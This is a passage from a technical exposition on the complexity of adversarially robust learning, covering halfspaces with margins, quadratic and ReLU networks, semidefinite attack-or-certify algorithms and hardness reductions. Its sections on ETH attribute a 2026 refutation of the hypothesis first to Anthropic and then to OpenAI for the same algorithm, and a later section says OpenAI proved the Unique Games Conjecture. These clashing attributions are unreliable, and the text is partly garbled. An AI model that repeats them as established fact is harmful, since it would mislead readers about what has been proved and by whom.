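The case λ = β = 0.1 shows why this works. If w classifies an example correctly before the random label flip and |w·x| > ρ, the penalty averaged over the flip is 0.18. This average doesn't depend on how large |w·x| is, because as |w·x| grows, the increasing penalty on a flipped label and the increasing reward on an unflipped one cancel on average. The average is 0.54 when |w·x| = ρ/2 and 0.9 when w·x = 0. Since the average for w\* is only 0.18 on every example, a halfspace with a nearly minimal total penalty can have only a few examples with |w·x| ≤ ρ/2.

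Stochastic mirror descent, a standard gradient method, finds such a halfspace in time polynomial in d, 1/ε, 1/ρ and 1/(1 − 2β). Its robust error at radius ρ/2 is at most β + ε. The β term is unavoidable because the error counts the flipped labels. The halved radius is missing from the paper's main theorem but appears in a later remark, according to which any constant γ above 1 can replace the factor of 2.

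### Labels without any promise

The cancellation fails if the wrong labels can sit anywhere, because a few of them far out in one direction can pull the minimizer away from w\*. In this agnostic setting, matching the best halfspace at the full radius is intractable for every p ≥ 2. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore allow a loss in the radius and a small factor in the error. Let OPT be the lowest robust error of any halfspace at radius ρ. Their learner outputs a halfspace with

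robust error at radius ρ/γ ≤ (1 + τ)·OPT + ε,

where γ > 1 and τ > 0 can be as close to 1 and 0 as desired, at a cost in running time.

Their algorithm relies on an online learner, which receives examples one at a time and updates w after each mistake. The simplest, the Perceptron of 1958, adds y·x to w whenever w misclassifies x. If a unit vector w\* has ℓ2 margin at least ρ on every example, each mistake raises w·w\* by at least ρ and raises ‖w‖² by at most 1. After M mistakes, Mρ ≤ w·w\* ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ √M, so M is at most 1/ρ², regardless of the dimension and the number of examples.

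A robust learner must also count an example as a mistake if w classifies it correctly with margin at most ρ/γ. Gentile's 2001 algorithm has a mistake bound M of order p/ρ² under this stricter count when γ is constant and p is finite. For ℓ∞, M is of order (log d)/ρ².

These bounds assume that some halfspace has margin ρ on every example the online learner sees. Agnostic data violate this assumption, so the algorithm tries to guess a short list of examples that satisfies it. Starting from an empty list, it proceeds as follows:

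1. Run the online learner on the list to obtain w.
2. Find the set T of training examples on which w has margin at most ρ/γ. If T is empty, output w.
3. Otherwise toss a coin. On heads, output w. On tails, add a random member of T to the list and return to step 1.

The algorithm stops after at most M + 1 additions. A training example is bad if the best halfspace w\* has margin at most ρ on it, and good otherwise. If w has robust error at most (1 + τ)·OPT on the training set, the output on heads is correct. If not, T contains more than 1 + τ times as many examples as there are bad ones, so a random member of T is good with probability at least τ/(1 + τ). For example, if 50 of 1,000 examples are bad and τ = 0.1, a halfspace that fails on 60 examples exceeds the limit of 55, but at least 10 of those 60 are good, so the algorithm draws a good one with probability at least 1/6.

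For τ up to 1, each round therefore goes well with probability at least τ/4. If every round goes well, the list contains only good examples, and the online learner made a mistake on each of them. The learner can make at most M mistakes, so the algorithm must output an acceptable w before the list grows longer than M. This happens with probability at least (τ/4)^(M+1), or 2^(−O(M log(1/τ))) when τ is small. Repeating the procedure 2^(O(M log(1/τ))) times and keeping the halfspace with the lowest robust error on the training set makes success likely. The dual-norm formula gives an efficient way to compute these errors.

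For fixed γ and τ, the running time is 2^(O(1/ρ²))·poly(d/ε) for each fixed finite p ≥ 2, and d^(O(1/ρ²))·poly(1/ε) for ℓ∞. The base changes from 2 to d because the ℓ∞ mistake bound has an extra factor of log d, and 2^((log₂ d)/ρ²) = d^(1/ρ²). Both times are polynomial if ρ is constant, and for finite p the time stays polynomial even if ρ shrinks like 1/√(log d). But halving ρ quadruples the exponent, so the guarantee is of little use for small perturbations. The number of examples grows much more slowly as ρ shrinks, and is of order 1/(ε²ρ²) for fixed finite p and (log d)/(ε²ρ²) for ℓ∞.

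*Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019) had already given a more complicated algorithm for ℓ2, which guesses directions instead of examples. If w fails on many points that w\* classifies correctly with a margin, those points vary strongly in the direction w\* − w. That direction must overlap with the leading eigenvectors of the points' second-moment matrix, so the algorithm tries a grid of corrections in the space these eigenvectors span. Its exponent is 1/(τρ²) up to logarithmic factors, whereas the newer algorithm has log(1/τ) in place of 1/τ.

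### Whether a proper learner could be faster

Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved a lower bound matching their ℓ∞ algorithm. For some constant γ above 1, no proper learner with approximation factor 1.5 runs in time f(1/ρ)·d^(o(1/ρ²))·poly(1/ε), for any function f. The proof assumes the randomized Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis (Gap-ETH), which is that no randomized algorithm can distinguish, in time 2^(o(n)), satisfiable 3-SAT formulas with n variables from formulas in which every assignment violates some fixed fraction of the clauses.

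The proof reduces from Label Cover, a labelling problem with m variables. Each constraint covers a group of Δ variables and requires their labels to agree once mapped to a common set of values. Trying all labellings of an instance of size n takes time n^(O(m)), and under Gap-ETH no algorithm can solve the problem, even approximately, in time f(m)·n^(o(m)) for any function f. The reduction creates one weight for each variable-label pair, and a labelling corresponds to weights of 1/m on the m chosen pairs.

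The key training inputs attach a random sign to each group and value, so w·x is a sum of m terms, each 1/m or −1/m. If all groups agree, their members share signs, and the sum is typically about √(Δ/m) in size. If no two members agree, the sum is typically about √(1/m). With m = 400 and Δ = 4, these sizes are 0.1 and 0.05, so agreement produces a larger margin. Since ρ is of order 1/√m, a learner that runs in time d^(o(1/ρ²)) would solve the labelling problem in time n^(o(m)). Older reductions tested only a few weights at a time, which limited the margin to order 1/m and would have given a weaker bound.

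In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted ETH. It also refuted Gap-ETH, because an algorithm that decides 3-SAT exactly also solves the gap version. The algorithm is deterministic, so it refutes the randomized forms of both hypotheses too. The ℓ∞ lower bound is therefore no longer supported, and neither is the conclusion that ℓ∞ perturbations are computationally harder than ℓp perturbations with finite p.

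This does not give a faster learner. The reduction turns learners into algorithms for the labelling problem, not the reverse, and, as Computational Complexity points out, a consequence of a false hypothesis can still be true. Even for 3-SAT, there has been no practical effect so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory.

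The 2019 lower bound for ℓ2 assumed randomized ETH and excluded, for any constant approximation factor, proper learners with running times such as 2^((1/ρ)^1.99)·poly(d/ε). As stated, this bound is no longer supported either. However, for a factor slightly above 1, its proof converts such a learner into an algorithm that solves the gap version of 3-SAT in time 2^(n^0.995). OpenAI's algorithm is slower, with an exponent of order n·log log n/√(log n). The ℓ2 bound would therefore still follow, at least for such factors, if the gap problem required time 2^(n^(1−o(1))), an assumption that OpenAI's algorithm does not contradict.

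Two other results of Diakonikolas and colleagues from 2019 do not depend on ETH. Unless NP = RP, no proper learner can come within a constant factor of the lowest ℓ2 margin error in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/ρ. Without the factor 1 + τ, even time f(1/ρ)·poly(d, 1/ε) is not enough unless randomized algorithms can solve W[1]-hard problems in fixed-parameter tractable time. The proof of the second result encodes the search for a clique of m vertices, with one weight per vertex and a margin of order 1/√m. Both results apply to learners that guarantee only a low ordinary error, so they also apply to robust learners. The refutation of ETH has put in doubt how fast the running time must grow with 1/ρ, but it must still grow faster than any polynomial unless NP = RP.

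All of these bounds are for proper learners on arbitrary distributions, not specifically for Gaussian inputs. Improper learners for ℓ2 margins can run in time 2^(1/ρ)·poly(d/ε), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, but the number of examples they need is also exponential in 1/ρ. Their guarantee covers only ordinary error, and the classifier they output is not a halfspace, so the dual-norm formula cannot certify its predictions. Diakonikolas and colleagues left open whether an improper learner could achieve robustness significantly faster than their algorithm.

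## Quadratic activations

Quadratic units, with σ(t) = t², make the whole network a quadratic polynomial. Expanding the squares in v_1(w_1·x + b_1)² + … + v_k(w_k·x + b_k)² + c gives an expression of the form xᵀAx + b·x + c′ with a symmetric matrix A. Conversely, diagonalizing A turns any quadratic polynomial into a network. A symmetric matrix has d orthonormal eigenvectors w_j with real eigenvalues λ_j, so

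xᵀAx = λ_1(w_1·x)² + … + λ_d(w_d·x)².

The eigenvectors are the hidden weights and the eigenvalues are the output weights. Where λ_j is not zero, completing the square absorbs the linear term along w_j into a bias. The rest of the linear term is a single function t = ℓ·x, which two more units can produce because t = ((t + 1)² − (t − 1)²)/4. This remainder is nonzero only if some eigenvalue is zero, in which case the quadratic part uses at most d − 1 units, so d + 1 units are always enough. The classifiers sgn(f(x)) with up to d + 1 quadratic units are therefore exactly the degree-2 polynomial threshold functions.

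The polynomial −(z1z2 + z2z3 + z1z3) will serve as an example. Its matrix has eigenvalues 1/2, 1/2 and −1, and as a network it has three units:

(z1 − z2)²/4 + (z1 + z2 − 2z3)²/12 − (z1 + z2 + z3)²/3.

### The worst Euclidean perturbation

The adversary maximizes a quadratic g(z) = zᵀAz + b·z + c, where A, b and c now include the shift to the input x and the sign of the flip. Over an ℓ2 ball this is the trust-region problem, and it has an exact efficient solution whatever the signs of the output weights. In the coordinates t_j = w_j·z the ball keeps its shape and the variables separate, so that

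g(z) = c + Σ (λ_j t_j² + β_j t_j), with Σ t_j² ≤ δ²,

where β_j = b·w_j. Take any μ ≥ 0 that exceeds every λ_j. Completing the square shows that λ_j t_j² + β_j t_j is at most μt_j² + β_j²/(4(μ − λ_j)), and summing over j gives

g(z) ≤ c + μδ² + Σ β_j²/(4(μ − λ_j)).

The two sides are equal at t_j = β_j/(2(μ − λ_j)) if this point has length exactly δ, or if μ = 0 and the point lies inside the ball. Its length shrinks as μ grows, so a one-dimensional search finds the right μ. In one degenerate case, the point is still shorter than δ when μ has decreased to the largest eigenvalue. Adding a multiple of the top eigenvector then brings its length to δ and preserves equality.

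In the example, every β_j is zero at the origin and the largest eigenvalue is 1/2, so the maximum over the ball is δ²/2, reached at (δ/√2, −δ/√2, 0).

### A semidefinite program for ℓ∞ perturbations

A box does not keep its shape under rotation, so the variables no longer separate. If all the output weights are negative, g is concave and convex programming still finds the maximum. For the general case, Awasthi and colleagues use a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem in which vectors replace the numbers z_i and inner products replace their products. A unit vector u_0 stands for the number 1:

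maximize Σ A_ij u_i·u_j + Σ b_i u_i·u_0 + c

subject to ‖u_i‖ ≤ δ for i = 1, …, d and ‖u_0‖ = 1.

Any z in the box gives a feasible choice u_i = z_i u_0 with value g(z), so the SDP value is at least the true maximum. If the SDP value is negative, no adversarial example exists within δ. Solvers compute this value in polynomial time to within any desired additive error.

The example shows how the two values can differ. It satisfies

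−(z1z2 + z2z3 + z1z3) = (z1² + z2² + z3² − (z1 + z2 + z3)²)/2.

The maximum over the box of radius 1 lies at a corner because the polynomial is linear in each coordinate. The coordinates of a corner are each 1 or −1, so their squares add up to 3. Their sum is odd, which means its square is at least 1. The maximum is therefore (3 − 1)/2 = 1, reached at (1, 1, −1). But three unit vectors in a plane at 120-degree angles sum to zero, so the SDP value is 3/2.

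Subtracting a threshold of 1.2 gives a network that classifies the origin as −1 and never exceeds −0.2 on the box, so it is robust at the origin for radius 1. The SDP value is 0.3, which is positive and therefore does not certify this robustness. Without the threshold, both maxima are proportional to δ², so the SDP certifies radii below √(1.2/1.5), or about 0.89, while the network is robust up to √1.2, or about 1.10.

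When the SDP value is not negative, the algorithm looks for an attack by turning the vectors back into numbers. Let u_i′ be the part of u_i orthogonal to u_0. The algorithm draws a vector ζ of independent standard Gaussians and sets

ẑ_i = u_i·u_0 + u_i′·ζ.

The second term has mean zero, and the average of (u_i′·ζ)(u_j′·ζ) is u_i′·u_j′. Hence

E[ẑ_i] = u_i·u_0 and E[ẑ_i ẑ_j] = (u_i·u_0)(u_j·u_0) + u_i′·u_j′ = u_i·u_j.

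These are the quantities in the SDP's objective, so the average of g(ẑ) equals the SDP value, which is at least the maximum of g over the box.

An average could in principle come from rare, enormous values. A general theorem about Gaussian variables excludes this: a polynomial of degree 2 reaches its mean with at least some fixed positive probability. The price is that ẑ may leave the box. Each coordinate is Gaussian with mean at most δ in absolute value and standard deviation at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − 2/d they all stay within (1 + 2√(ln d))·δ. For large d a single draw therefore succeeds on both counts with constant probability, and for small d a larger constant in the radius has the same effect. Repeating the draw O(log(1/η)) times brings the failure probability down to η. The result is an attack-or-certify algorithm with

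γ = O(√log d).

For an image of 784 pixels, the expression 1 + 2√(ln d) is about 6.2.

In the example, the three vectors are orthogonal to u_0 and span a plane, so only two Gaussian coordinates matter, and g(ẑ) is ¾ of their squared length. The probability that g(ẑ) reaches 1.5 is 1/e, about 37%. One such draw gives roughly (1.41, −0.71, −0.71), which flips the network with threshold 1.2 but lies outside the box of radius 1.

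Treating u_0 separately handles linear terms. For a purely linear g, the optimal vectors are δu_0 and −δu_0, the random part vanishes, and the rounding returns the exact maximizer. Earlier algorithms did not have to handle a linear term. Gaussian rounding also works for shapes other than a box. Hazan and Kale (2006), in *Approximating Quadratic Programs with Positive Semidefinite Constraints*, analyse quadratic maximization under any list of constraints defined by positive semidefinite matrices, which includes the cube as a special case.

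### Quadratic programming and the limits of the attack

Maximizing q(x) = Σ a_ij x_i x_j over pairs i < j, with each x_i equal to 1 or −1, is a much-studied problem called quadratic programming. It is the adversary's ℓ∞ problem for a polynomial without squares or linear terms. Because q(tx) = t²q(x), scaling the radius by γ scales the value by γ². The SDP attack therefore approximates quadratic programming within O(log d). In *SDP gaps and UGC-hardness for Max-Cut-Gain*, Khot and O'Donnell (2009) trace this guarantee to work by Nesterov, by Nemirovski, Roos and Terlaky, and by Megretski.

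The correspondence also implies that the attack problem is hard if approximating the maximum of q is hard. Suppose it is hard to tell whether the maximum of q is above hs or below s, for some factor h. Let γ ≤ √h, and consider the network q(z) − γ²s at the origin with δ = 1. If the maximum of q is above hs, an attack exists within radius 1. If it is below s, none exists even within radius γ. An attack-or-certify algorithm with this γ would therefore distinguish the two cases.

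It took two decades to settle how large h can be. Charikar and Wirth derived NP-hardness for factors below 13/11 from Max-Cut. In *On Non-Approximability for Quadratic Programs*, Arora, Berger and colleagues (2005) raised the factor to (log d)^c for some constant c > 0, assuming that some NP problem has no quasi-polynomial algorithm, meaning one that runs in time 2^((log n)^k) for a constant k. They start from Label Cover, the labelling problem behind the lower bounds for halfspaces, and encode each vertex's label as a function on a cube of ±1 variables. A valid label corresponds to a function that copies one coordinate. Large negative coefficients penalize every function that is far from linear. Problems like Max-Cut can't include this penalty because their weights all have the same sign.

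The reduction of Arora and colleagues runs in polynomial time when the number of labels R is constant, and its gap still grows with R. This implies, although they do not state it, that quadratic programming is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor. In *Near Optimal Alphabet-Soundness Tradeoff PCPs*, Minzer and Zheng (2024) raised the hardness factor to (log d)^(1−o(1)) under quasi-polynomial reductions, which almost matches the factor that known algorithms achieve.

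This means no constant γ is achievable for the ℓ∞ attack on quadratic networks unless NP = RP. Under the stronger assumption that NP has no randomized quasi-polynomial algorithms, γ must be at least (log d)^(1/2−o(1)), so the SDP attack is nearly optimal. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect that assumption, because the 3-SAT algorithm it uses takes far longer than quasi-polynomial time.

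A cleverer rounding of the same SDP would not help either, because Khot and O'Donnell construct explicit instances whose SDP value exceeds the true maximum by a factor of order log d. They also study the case where no coefficient is positive, as in the example. This case amounts to finding a cut that beats a random one. If the best cut contains a fraction 1/2 + ε of the edges, an efficient algorithm finds one with 1/2 + Ω(ε/log(1/ε)). Khot and O'Donnell show that improving this gain by more than a constant factor is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture, which is still open, holds.

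Some structures make the ℓ∞ attack easier. If the graph with an edge between i and j wherever a_ij is nonzero can be coloured with a bounded number of colours so that neighbours differ, efficient algorithms reach a constant factor, as *Approximating Sparse Quadratic Programs* (2020) recounts. With two colours, the factor in value is about 1.78, so γ is about 1.34. A 1998 theorem of Nesterov gives γ = √(π/2), about 1.25, for quadratic networks without biases whose output weights are all positive. Even the general factor of √log d is better than what is possible for ReLU units, where no finite γ can be achieved when output weights of both signs are allowed.

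### Turning an attack into a learner

The value g(x) of a polynomial at a fixed point is linear in its coefficients. This holds for the products x_i x_j as much as for the x_i, and it makes robust fitting a convex problem. For each training example and each perturbation z within δ, the requirement

y_i g(x_i + z) > 0

is a linear constraint on the coefficients of g. There are infinitely many such constraints, but together they still define a convex set. A quadratic polynomial in 784 variables has 308,505 coefficients, which is large but polynomial in d.

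As with halfspaces, the ellipsoid method can search this set, but always finding a violated constraint when there is one would mean solving the adversary's problem exactly. Awasthi and colleagues use their approximate attack instead, and run it at the smaller radius δ/γ:

1. The ellipsoid method proposes a polynomial g.
2. If g misclassifies a training example, that example gives a violated constraint.
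3. Otherwise, the attack runs at each example. If it finds a perturbation ẑ that flips the answer, then ẑ has size at most γ·(δ/γ) = δ. Every polynomial that is robust at radius δ satisfies y_i g(x_i + ẑ) > 0, so this is again a violated constraint.
4. If the attack finds nothing, it has certified g at radius δ/γ on every example, and the learner outputs g.

The learner therefore has the same γ as the attack. Because the attack is randomized, each run may fail with probability η/(NT), where N is the number of examples and T is the maximum number of iterations. A union bound then keeps the total failure probability at most η. For degree-2 polynomial threshold functions and ℓ∞ perturbations, the theorem gives a proper learner with γ = O(√log d).

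Awasthi and colleagues bound the number of examples by treating the polynomial as a halfspace over the products x_i x_j, which gives order (d² + log(1/η))/ε² up to logarithmic factors. This exact bound lacks a full proof because the halfspace theorem they use assumes that the perturbations form the same norm ball around every point, which is no longer true when they are expressed in terms of the products. Standard bounds on eliminating quantifiers from polynomial inequalities still show that the number of examples needed is at most polynomial in d.

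The argument needs a class that is closed under addition, rescaling, adding constants and translating the input. Quadratic polynomials satisfy this, but networks with a fixed small number of units do not, because the sum of two networks with k units may need 2k. So even if a network with two quadratic units fits the data robustly, the learner may return one with d + 1 units.

The theorem holds for any ℓp norm, as Awasthi and colleagues remark. They do not spell out the ℓ2 case, but combining their theorem with the exact solution of the trust-region problem gives a proper learner with γ = 1. It does not even need the ellipsoid method with an attack inside. By the bound with μ above, a polynomial is nonnegative in the direction of the label throughout the ℓ2 ball exactly when some μ_i ≥ 0 makes

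y_i g(x_i + z) − μ_i(δ² − ‖z‖²) ≥ 0 for every z.

A quadratic polynomial in z is nonnegative everywhere if and only if a certain matrix is positive semidefinite. Here the entries of that matrix are linear in μ_i and the coefficients of g, so robust fitting is a single SDP with one extra variable per example. Fitting robustly realizable data under Euclidean perturbations is as tractable for quadratic classifiers as for halfspaces.

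All of this depends on realizability. *Hardness Results for Agnostically Learning Low-Degree Polynomial Threshold Functions* (Diakonikolas, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2010) shows that, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, even when some polynomial threshold function of fixed degree gets 99% of the labels right, no efficient algorithm can find one of the same degree that gets 51% right. This problem involves no perturbations, and it is NP-hard if the conjecture is true.

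### A lower bound for learning that does not hold

A learner can avoid polynomials that are difficult to attack, so Awasthi and colleagues design training data to leave it essentially one choice. They add an input t to the d variables of a quadratic program q and intend the learner to choose the classifier sgn(q(x) − t).

The key example is x = 0, t = 2δ, with label −1. An ℓ∞ adversary with radius δ can lower t to δ and raise q by δ² times the maximum of q over the corners of the unit box. If that maximum is below 1/δ, q rises by less than δ and the label does not change. If it is above h/δ, a perturbation of radius rδ can raise q by more than r²hδ, which flips the label when r² = 2/h. The radius at which the classifier is robust therefore differs between the two cases by a factor of order √h.

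About 6d² further examples are meant to force any correct polynomial, rescaled so that t has coefficient −1, to be close to the intended one. Suppose the intended coefficient of x_i x_j is a > 0 and the learned one is a′. The intended term equals 1 at x_i = x_j = 1/√a, and a label of −1 there with t = 2 forces a′ below about 2a. Doubling x_i and x_j makes the intended term 4, and a label of +1 with t = 1 then forces a′ above about a/4. Examples with a single nonzero x_i limit the coefficients of the squares and of the products x_i t. Six examples on the t-axis, including t = ±2δ, limit the coefficient of t² and the constant term.

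Awasthi and colleagues conclude from this construction that, unless NP = RP, no efficient algorithm can distinguish data that some degree-2 polynomial threshold function fits robustly at radius δ from data that none fits robustly at a radius of order δ/√h. If so, no proper learner could have γ below order √h, and their own learner would be nearly optimal. Dutta (2020), in *Learning under Adversarial Resilience*, states the same bound for learners that output a degree-2 polynomial threshold function.

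The proof has a gap at the example x = 0, t = −2δ, whose label is +1. The intended classifier must be robust there too, but the adversary now tries to lower q, and the proof bounds only how far q can rise. Take q(x) = −100(x1x2 + x2x3 + x1x3) and δ = 1/120. The maximum of q over the corners is 100, which is below 1/δ as required. But moving x to (δ, δ, δ) lowers q by 300δ² = 2.5δ, and moving t to −δ leaves only δ to offset it, so the value is −1.5δ and the label flips.

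An efficient proper learner with constant γ exists, so better examples cannot close the gap. Awasthi and colleagues do not give such a learner, but it follows from Grothendieck's inequality. The learner can shift the constant term. If the maximum of q is small and its minimum is very negative, the positive examples have to lie far from the boundary, and moving the boundary towards them makes room on the negative side. After the shift, only the largest absolute value of q matters, which is much easier to approximate than its maximum.

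### Learning with a constant radius loss

Let g be a quadratic polynomial that is robust at ℓ∞ radius δ on data with both labels, and let q(x) = xᵀAx be its quadratic part, now including squares. Write P for the maximum of q over the box [−1, 1]^d and Q for the maximum of −q. Around an example x,

g(x + z) = g(x) + G·z + q(z),

where G is the gradient of g at x. Averaging over z and −z removes the linear term. Robustness therefore implies g(x) ≥ δ²Q at every positive example and −g(x) ≥ δ²P at every negative one. Now add the constant δ²(P − Q)/2 to g. Every example then satisfies

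y·g(x) ≥ δ²(P + Q)/2.

The linear term needs a bound as well. Before the shift, g withstood the perturbation that changes each coordinate by δ in the direction that G makes most harmful. For the shifted g this gives y·g(x) ≥ δ‖G‖₁ − δ²(P + Q)/2, where ‖G‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of G. Adding the two inequalities gives

y·g(x) ≥ δ‖G‖₁/2.

Next, let S be the maximum of Σ A_ij u_i·v_j over all vectors u_i and v_j of length at most 1. S is the value of an SDP and is at least |q(z)| for every z in the box. Grothendieck's inequality bounds S by a constant times the maximum of xᵀAy over all pairs of points x and y in the box. Khot and O'Donnell quote Krivine's value for the constant, about 1.78. Because xᵀAy = q((x + y)/2) − q((x − y)/2), that maximum is at most P + Q, so S is at most 1.79(P + Q).

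The learner looks for a quadratic polynomial that satisfies, at every training example,

y_i g(x_i) ≥ (δ/γ)‖G_i‖₁ + (δ/γ)²S.

The left side is linear in the coefficients of g and the right side is convex in them, so convex programming can find a solution or show that none exists. Requiring the left side to exceed the right by 1 excludes the zero polynomial. For the shifted g, the right side is at most 2/γ + 3.58/γ² times the left side. With γ = 3.2 this factor is about 0.975, so a solution exists whenever the data are robustly realizable at radius δ. The right side also bounds how much g can change within radius δ/γ, so any solution is robust at that radius. If all the labels agree, a constant classifier suffices.

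This gives a proper learner for quadratic classifiers with γ = 3.2 in every dimension, whereas γ grows like √log d for the learner built on the attack. The same inequality certifies the learned network on new inputs, which requires computing S once. If the program has no solution, no degree-2 polynomial threshold function fits the data robustly at radius δ. The program therefore distinguishes the two cases of the claimed lower bound once h exceeds some constant. Since quadratic programming is NP-hard to approximate within every constant factor, the lower bound as stated would imply NP = RP.

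### Hardness at the full radius

A different reduction by Awasthi and colleagues shows that deciding whether a robust quadratic classifier exists is hard if no loss in the radius is allowed. It uses examples that determine the polynomial exactly. Again let q be a quadratic program and t an extra input, now with sgn(t − q(x)) as the intended classifier. The reduction takes random points x far from the origin and sets t = q(x), so each point (x, t) lies on the intended boundary. Beside each point, it places two examples with opposite labels, displaced by δ in every coordinate and in opposite directions. The signs of the gradient of q determine these directions, which keeps the intended boundary outside both perturbation boxes.

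The two boxes touch only at the boundary point, so a classifier that is robust at both examples must change its label exactly at that point. Perturbations must be strictly smaller than δ, since otherwise the shared corner would need both labels. With more than (d + 1)² such pairs, the only quadratic polynomial that vanishes at all the boundary points is t − q(x), up to scaling. A final example, at x = 0 and t = δ²s + δ with label +1, is robust if the maximum of q is below s and not robust if it is above s. Deciding whether the data are robustly realizable therefore solves quadratic programming exactly.

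The argument can tolerate errors if the dataset contains d³ copies of the last example and d³ of the pairs, for a total of 3d³ examples. A classifier with robust error below 1/4 fails on fewer than 0.75d³ of them. It must therefore be robust on at least one copy of the last example and on both members of more than d³/4 pairs, which is enough to determine the polynomial when d is large. So, unless NP = RP, for every ε below 1/4 no efficient algorithm can distinguish data on which some degree-2 polynomial threshold function has robust error zero from data on which every such function has robust error above ε.

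This result applies to proper learners that report failure when no robust classifier exists. A learner that can assume realizability solves these instances easily by computing the midpoint of each pair and recovering q by linear algebra. An improper learner can fit the training data robustly by predicting the label of the nearest example, because robust realizability keeps examples with opposite labels at least 2δ apart, but this rule may generalize badly. The proof also requires the boxes to touch, which happens only when γ = 1. Neither the reduction nor the convex program covers fixed factors between 1 and 3.2.

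### Higher degrees

For polynomials of any fixed degree, robust fitting is still convex in the coefficients, and the reduction from learning to attacking still holds. Awasthi and colleagues left open how to carry out the attack for higher degrees, because the existing approximation algorithms handle only homogeneous polynomials, in which every term has the same degree. The adversary's polynomial is rarely homogeneous, since moving the origin to the input x creates terms of every lower degree.

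Finding the worst ℓ2 perturbation exactly is also NP-hard for polynomial threshold functions of degree 4. Motzkin and Straus proved in 1965 that if y_1, …, y_d are nonnegative and sum to 1, the maximum of 2Σ y_i y_j, summed over the edges of a graph, is 1 − 1/m, where m is the size of the largest clique. Substituting y_i = z_i² turns this into the maximum of a degree-4 polynomial over the unit ℓ2 ball. For a triangle, the maximum is 2/3, reached when each z_i² is 1/3. Computing the maximum for a general graph gives the size of its largest clique, which is NP-hard to find.

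## ReLU networks: semidefinite and linear relaxations

The ReLU can be written as σ(t) = (t + |t|)/2, the average of a linear term and an absolute value. Awasthi and colleagues use this identity to write the attack on a ReLU network in a form close to the quadratic problem that their semidefinite program handles.

### Units that help the attacker and units that resist

The adversary again maximizes g(z) = Σ v_j σ(w_j·(x + z) + b_j) + c over the box of radius δ, and succeeds if the maximum is positive. Splitting every unit into its two halves produces a linear function of z and a sum of absolute values. An absolute value enters with a plus sign if v_j is positive and with a minus sign if v_j is negative. Collecting the two groups gives

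g(z) = ‖c_2 + Az‖₁ + c_1·z − ‖β + Bz‖₁ + c_0,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. A unit with v_j > 0 contributes the row v_j w_j/2 to A and the entry v_j(w_j·x + b_j)/2 to c_2. A unit with v_j < 0 contributes to B and β in the same way, with |v_j| in place of v_j. The vector c_1 is half the sum of all the v_j w_j.

The units in A help the attacker, because g rises as their inputs move away from zero in either direction. The units in B resist, because g falls. If A is empty, g is concave and a linear program finds the exact maximum. If B is empty, a second set of variables y_j between −1 and 1 can stand for the signs inside the absolute values:

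‖c_2 + Az‖₁ = max over y of y·(c_2 + Az).

The attack then maximizes y·Az + c_1·z + c_2·y + c_0, a quadratic polynomial in y and z together. The only difference from the attack on a quadratic network is that, while the perturbation z may grow by the factor γ, y must stay in its box because it represents signs.

When both groups are present, the same trick turns the resisting part into a minimum, so the adversary's problem becomes a maximum over z and y of a minimum over further signs. The hard instances for exact search combine the two groups. In the signed cut network, edges with positive weight go into A and edges with negative weight go into B, and no efficient algorithm achieves any finite γ for this network unless P = NP. The spikes of Froese and colleagues also require both signs.

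### A constant factor without resisting units

Suppose B is empty, the hidden units have no biases and the adversary starts at x = 0, so that c_2 = 0. Replacing z by −z leaves ‖Az‖₁ unchanged, so the adversary can always make c_1·z nonnegative. The adversary therefore maximizes ‖Az‖₁ + |c_1·z|, which equals ‖A′z‖₁, where A′ is A with c_1 added as an extra row.

Let M be the maximum of ‖A′z‖₁ over the box of radius δ, and let S be the value of the SDP that replaces every z_i and y_j by a vector. By Grothendieck's inequality,

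M ≤ S ≤ 1.79·M.

Alon and Naor's 2004 algorithm turns the vectors into a perturbation z with ‖A′z‖₁ of at least S/1.79. If S + c_0 is negative, the network is robust at radius δ. Otherwise the perturbation 1.79·z lies in the box of radius 1.79δ and raises g to at least S + c_0, because scaling z by 1.79 scales ‖A′z‖₁ by the same factor. This procedure is an attack-or-certify algorithm with γ = 1.79.

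This factor can hardly be improved. Raghavendra and Steurer showed in 2009 that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no factor below the best constant in Grothendieck's inequality is possible. That constant lies between 1.67 and 1.79. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* in October 2026 that OpenAI had proved the conjecture, so this limit now depends only on P ≠ NP.

The argument fails when c_2 is not zero. The attacker needs to increase ‖c_2 + Az‖₁ above ‖c_2‖₁, its value at z = 0, but Grothendieck's inequality controls only the norm as a whole, and ‖c_2‖₁ may make up most of it.

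### The semidefinite program and its rounding

For the general case, Awasthi and colleagues keep the vectors u_0 and u_i of the quadratic SDP and add vectors s_j for the y_j:

maximize Σ A_ji s_j·u_i + Σ c_1i u_i·u_0 + Σ c_2j s_j·u_0 − Σ r_j + c_0

subject to ‖u_i‖ ≤ δ, ‖s_j‖ ≤ 1, ‖u_0‖ = 1 and r_j ≥ |β_j + Σ B_ji u_i·u_0|.

As before, a negative SDP value proves that the network is robust at radius δ.

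The rounding adds Gaussian noise, as for quadratic networks, but on two scales. Let u_i′ and s_j′ be the parts of the vectors orthogonal to u_0, let ζ be a standard Gaussian vector, and let κ be a small number of order 1/√(log k). The algorithm sets

ẑ_i = u_i·u_0 + (1/κ)·u_i′·ζ and ŷ_j = s_j·u_0 + κ·s_j′·ζ.

The factors κ and 1/κ cancel in the product ŷ_j ẑ_i, so its average is still s_j·u_i. The noise in y becomes small enough that y may stay in its box, but the perturbation z needs a larger radius.

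This does not give a bound on γ, for two reasons. First, if s_j·u_0 is just below 1, even a little noise can push ŷ_j above 1. Second, for the resisting units, r_j depends only on the average of ẑ. The noise around that average makes |β_j + Σ B_ji ẑ_i| larger, and the SDP does not account for this increase.

A network with eight ReLU units shows how much the SDP can miss:

f(z) = |z1| + |z2| − |z1 + z2| − |z1 − z2| − 0.1.

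The two subtracted absolute values add up to twice the larger of |z1| and |z2|, so f never exceeds −0.1 and no perturbation changes the classification. But the SDP allows u_1 and u_2 to be orthogonal to u_0, which makes every r_j zero. The resisting units then contribute nothing, and the SDP value at the origin is 2δ − 0.1, so the SDP certifies nothing for δ ≥ 0.05.

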